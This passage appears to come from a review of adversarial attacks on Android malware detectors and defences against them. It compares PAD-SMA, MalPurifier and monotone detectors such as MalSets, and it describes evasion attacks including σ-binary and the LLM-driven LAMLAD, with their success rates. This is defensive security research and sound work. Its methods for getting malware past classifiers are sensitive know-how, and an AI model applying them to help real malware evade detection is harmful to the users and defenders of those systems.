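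DeepTrust's strong result on app files also needs a test against a better attack. Scano and colleagues, two of whom helped to organise the competition, developed one but did not test it on DeepTrust. Their attack first measures which kinds of change affect a detector most. It could make up to 300 changes and 40 queries per app. Against Drebin, it succeeded with 96% of the malware that the detector had caught in the competition's data; against SecSVM, it succeeded with 95%. The competition's own attack, limited to 100 changes, had success rates of about 95% against Drebin and 85% against SecSVM. When the researchers ran 50 of their altered apps on a phone, 46 still made the same monitored system calls as the originals.

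## Tests by other researchers and the monotone alternative

Most of the results so far come from the people who built the defences. Two other groups have tested PAD-SMA, and one also tested AT-MaxMA. Their results differ sharply, probably because one group searched much longer for evasive vectors. Neither group tested the 2020 ensembles, ADE-MA and dADE-MA.

### MalPurifier and PAD-SMA on older and newer apps

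In *MalPurifier*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared PAD-SMA with their own defence. They trained both on the Drebin malware with 47,770 benign apps, and again on about 22,000 Androzoo apps from 2021, half of them malicious. As in the PAD study, they kept 10,000 features and left out those that are easy to rename.

MalPurifier puts a denoising autoencoder in front of an undefended network, which classifies the restored vector. For training, Zhou and colleagues altered malware to different degrees, from no change to the largest change their search could find. They also randomly flipped about 0.1% of the entries in benign vectors so that the autoencoder would learn to keep benign apps recognizable. Its loss gives equal weight to the distance between the restored vector and the original and the distance between their representations in one of the network's internal layers.

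The table gives the percentage of malware that each system caught under white-box attacks. The first column repeats the original PAD results for comparison.

| Attack | PAD-SMA, Drebin, original | PAD-SMA, Drebin, retest | PAD-SMA, Androzoo | MalPurifier, Drebin | MalPurifier, Androzoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.64 | 94.06 | 98.20 | 95.08 | 99.41 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 89.72 | 77.83 | 40.41 | 99.72 | 99.41 |
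| PGD-ℓ2 | 97.18 | 92.30 | 98.34 | 95.08 | 97.75 |
| iMaxMA | 88.73 | 77.83 | 40.41 | 95.08 | 97.44 |
| SMA | 94.46 | 88.22 | 76.73 | 95.08 | 99.41 |

On Drebin, the retest broadly confirms the original figures. PAD-SMA's detection rate under these attacks was 5 to 12 percentage points lower than in the original tests, but it was also 3.6 points lower without an attack. The same attacks did the most damage, and the orthogonal attacks again had no effect. On the newer apps, however, PAD-SMA caught only 40.41% of malware under iMaxMA. AT-MA had also been much weaker on Androzoo than on Drebin.

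Retraining the same defence can produce a very different network. AT-rFGSM detected 44.46% of the Drebin malware under the PGD-ℓ1 attack in the PAD study but 0.19% in the retest, so differences of a few points between the two studies mean little.

MalPurifier's own results look too good. Most white-box attacks did not change its detection rate on Drebin at all, and PGD-ℓ1 raised it from 95.08% to 99.72%. An attack that makes malware easier to detect is not working properly. Mimicry, which needs no gradients, got at least 40% of the malware past MalPurifier. This is a warning sign of misleading gradients, and PAD-SMA had shown it too. Zhou and colleagues explain that the autoencoder tends to restore malware that imitates a benign app as if it were benign, so their defence remains vulnerable to mimicry, as PAD-SMA was.

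MalPurifier also flagged more benign apps than PAD-SMA, 2.55% against 1.70% on Drebin and 2.30% against 0.90% on Androzoo. Its main advantage is that it trains faster, taking about 12 minutes on Drebin compared with six hours for PAD-SMA.

In a further test, the detectors used statistics on how code in one software package calls code in another. The attackers altered the apps themselves, and a change that crashed an app counted as a failure. Against five such attacks, PAD-SMA caught 47% to 75% of the malware and MalPurifier caught 79% to 94%. But Zhou and colleagues had added 500 disguised apps to MalPurifier's training data for this test, which may explain part of its lead.

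### A longer search finds far more evasive vectors

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA on Malscan with full knowledge of both models. They ran gradient attacks for 10,000 steps, whereas the PAD study had used 500 for PGD-ℓ1 and 200 for PGD-ℓ2. They also tuned each attack's settings to the defence.

Their new attack, σ-binary, looks for the smallest number of changed features that evades detection. An exact count has no useful gradient, so the attack uses the approximation

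$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to entry $i$ and $\sigma$ is a small positive number. An unchanged entry contributes 0 and a clearly changed one almost 1. At the end, the attack doesn't round all entries at once. It starts again from the original vector and applies the changes one at a time, largest first, until the app evades detection. It also stops pushing against one model once that model is fooled by a set margin, which limits the perturbation waste that Bryniarski and colleagues had described.

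The table again gives the percentage of malware caught. (The paper heads its table "Accuracy", but the values are attack success rates, so the retest figures here are 100 minus those values.)

| Attack | AT-MaxMA, original | AT-MaxMA, retest | PAD-SMA, original | PAD-SMA, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | 71.68 | 67.24 | 84.87 | 30.86 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 81.55 | 8.25 | 95.90 | 20.10 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 99.52 | 15.91 | 99.45 | 24.48 |
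| Mimicry | 52.48 | 16.91 | 53.68 | 32.80 |
| σ-binary | – | 3.38 | – | 5.44 |

Only the result for AT-MaxMA under PGD-ℓ1 comes close to the original. Poor copies of the two defences are unlikely to explain the other differences, because both made about as many errors on unaltered apps as in the PAD study. AT-MaxMA, for example, flagged 9.61% of benign apps, compared with 8.84% originally. The mimicry figures are harder to compare because they depend on how many benign apps the attacker tries to imitate.

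If both studies allowed the same changes, evasive vectors existed for at least 94.56% of the malware, and the attacks in the PAD study missed most of them. This largely answers the question raised by the orthogonal attacks, since it suggests that PAD-SMA was hard to search rather than robust. It is also compatible with PAD's theorem on the inner search, which guarantees almost nothing after 50 or 100 steps.

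The new rounding method explains only a small part of the difference. When used with an older attack, σ-zero, it raised the success rate against PAD-SMA to 79.64%, from 69.91% with the next best method. The longer search and tuned settings probably account for most of the rest.

An unlimited number of changes favours the attacker, so Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also counted successes within fixed limits:

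| Malware that evaded detection (%) | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 |

Adversarial training clearly helped against attackers who could make only a few changes. Here AT-MaxMA did better than PAD-SMA, which reverses their order in the PAD study. The adversary detector was useful mainly against attackers who didn't know about it. When σ-binary targeted only the malware detector, 3.32% of the malware got past PAD-SMA, while 97.91% got past ICNN, whose convex adversary detector was trained only on noise.

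These tests count "not sure" as a detection. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi applied the same rule to benign apps, PAD-SMA's false-positive rate was 10.43%. The 8.58% rate in the PAD study counts only the benign apps that the malware detector flags, so it understates the false positives that come with that robustness.

The altered apps in this study were never rebuilt, so some of the evasive vectors may not correspond to any working program. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) say that the real-world value of adversarial training is poorly understood, partly because earlier studies examined factors such as the realism of the attacked examples one at a time.

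### Retraining against LAMLAD

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025), in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, tested adversarial training against LAMLAD, an attack that uses large language models to choose which features to add to malware. LAMLAD succeeded up to 97% of the time against three kinds of Android detector. Adversarial training lowered its success rate by more than 30% on average.

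That improvement applies to what Lan and Nait-Abdesselam call LAMLAD-style attacks, so the test attacks came from the same kind of generator as the training examples. It is comparable to the 2018 Windows study's results for networks tested against the attack they were trained on, and it is little evidence of protection against other attacks. If the reduction applied to the highest success rate, about two thirds of the attacks would still work, whether "30%" means percentage points or a share of the original rate.

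LAMLAD only adds features. Against attackers with this restriction, a developer can choose a kind of detector that needs no attacked training examples.

### How a monotone detector defeats additions

A classifier is monotone if adding a feature can never lower its malware score. Let $S$ be the set of features in an app, $o$ any set of added features and $f$ the score. Then

$$f(S\cup o)\ge f(S).$$

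Suppose a simple detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is at least 2. Sending text messages has a weight of 2 and reading the contact list a weight of 1. An ordinary detector may also learn negative weights for features common in benign apps, say −1 each for an advertising library and a settings screen. A monotone detector can't use negative weights, so it gives both features a weight of 0.

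| Version of the malware | Ordinary detector | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sends texts and reads contacts | 3, malicious | 3, malicious |
| Same, with an advertising library and a settings screen added | 1, benign | 3, malicious |
| Reads contacts, sending of texts hidden | 1, benign | 1, benign |

The attacker can add any number of features in any order, and the monotone score stays at 3 or rises. This holds whether the attacker follows gradients, imitates a benign app or asks a language model. Combining several attacks doesn't help, because the combination still only adds features. Side-effect features can't lower the score either, so the guarantee also covers real programs, as long as the feature extractor still finds every original feature.

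Hiding a feature breaks that condition. If the attacker disguises the call that sends text messages, the feature is missing from the detector's input and the score falls to 1. Monotonicity doesn't protect against this, and it prevents the detector from treating a feature's absence as a sign of an attack, because a monotone score can never rise when a feature disappears.

The guarantee also brings false alarms on unaltered apps. A legitimate messaging app may send texts, read contacts and contain both an advertising library and a settings screen. The ordinary detector gives it a score of 1 and passes it, while the monotone detector gives it 3 and flags it. A detector that flagged every app would also be monotone, so a detector can have this property without being accurate.

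### MalSets, a more accurate monotone detector

Herzog and colleagues designed a monotone detector called MalSets to reduce this cost. A text encoder first turns the name of each feature into a list of numbers. A small neural network $\phi$ then processes each feature separately and returns 200 values, or channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any feature in the app produces. The score is

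$$f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0,$$

where $b$ is a constant. A new feature can raise the maximum in a channel or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it. Since no weight $w_j$ is negative, the score can't fall either. The network $\phi$ may use negative weights internally because it never sees two features at once, so an added feature cannot change what it returns for an old one.

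The text encoder lets MalSets use features that did not exist when it was trained. In Hypercube, the collection of 224,965 Google Play apps that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period never occur in the training year. A fixed list of 10,000 features misses all of these. It also makes apps look more alike, which is a particular problem for a monotone detector because a benign app that contains every listed feature of a malicious app must score at least as high. This conflict affected 32% of the malware with the fixed list and 3% when the detector could use every string.

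The researchers trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labeled ones. They report results for July 2022 to December 2024, when 9.5% of the apps were malicious. Five attackers, from one who chose code at random to one with full knowledge of the model, could add as many as 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app. The last column gives the share of malware that each detector caught before the strongest attack but missed after it.

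| Detector | Monotone? | F1 without an attack (%) | Evasion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets with an unrestricted last layer | no | 48.1 | 96.5 |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | no | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| MalSets | yes | 38.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network | no | 37.5 | 100.0 |
| MonoGBT, an earlier monotone detector | yes | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepDrebin with no negative weights | yes | 13.1 | 0.0 |

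The zeros are mathematically guaranteed, so the tests could only have revealed a programming error. The new finding is the F1 of 38.4%, slightly above that of an ordinary network and 14.5 points above MonoGBT's. Flagging every app would give an F1 of about 17% at this share of malware, so earlier monotone detectors were hardly usable on this data.

The restriction still lowers the MalSets F1 by about a fifth, from 48.1% to 38.4%. Even the unrestricted F1 is far below the results above 90% on Drebin and Malscan, partly because the detectors had to classify apps newer than their original training data. An F1 of 38.4% can come with very different false-positive rates. When 9.5% of apps are malware, a detector could reach it by catching 30% of the malware and flagging 2.8% of benign apps, or by catching half of the malware and flagging 11.6% of benign apps.

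Herzog and colleagues also ran a test that resembles adversarial training. The attacker altered all the malware in every month, and some of it entered the monthly updates with correct labels. The unrestricted version of MalSets learned from these examples, and its evasion rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. Its F1 on the attacked data was 36.7%, compared with 38.4% for MalSets. When the attacker also pushed each app's score far enough to keep it out of the sample chosen for labeling, the unrestricted version's F1 dropped to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. Learning from attacked malware replaced much of the protection that the unrestricted version lost by giving up the guarantee, but the detector faced the same attack in training and in testing.

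### Additions, hidden features and false alarms

Training against a mixture of attacks can prepare a detector for attacks that hide features as well as attacks that add them, because the developer chooses which changes the training attacks may make. MalSets is secure only against attacks that add features, but it covers all of these, including imitation attacks that only add benign features. Herzog and colleagues leave the hiding of malicious features as an open problem, which is a serious omission for Android, where an attacker can disguise some system calls.

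Nobody has measured how much of the damage to PAD-SMA came from each kind of change. Repeating the σ-binary attack with additions only would be a simple way to find out. If nearly all the malware still evaded detection, a monotone detector would remove most of that weakness. If the attack's success rate fell sharply, hidden features would be the more urgent problem.

The robustness of a mixture-trained detector is measured by attacking it, so a better attack can lower the result, as happened to PAD-SMA on Malscan. A monotone detector instead guarantees that a better search can't lower its score. However, the guarantee protects only malware that the detector catches before the attack, and MalSets may miss a good deal of malware even without an attack.

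Both approaches add a considerable number of false alarms, although the different datasets make them hard to compare. On Malscan, PAD-SMA lowered F1 from 97.42% to 94.74%, a loss that appears much smaller than that of MalSets partly because half of the Malscan apps are malicious. If only 9.5% were malicious, as in the Hypercube tests, the error rates that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured would give an F1 of about 86% for the undefended network and 66% for PAD-SMA. That is a loss of 23%, about as large as the 20% that MalSets loses.

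A developer could combine the two ideas by training a monotone detector on malware with some of its features hidden. Training would need no examples of added features, so the developer could use the whole search to find the features whose loss most weakens detection.
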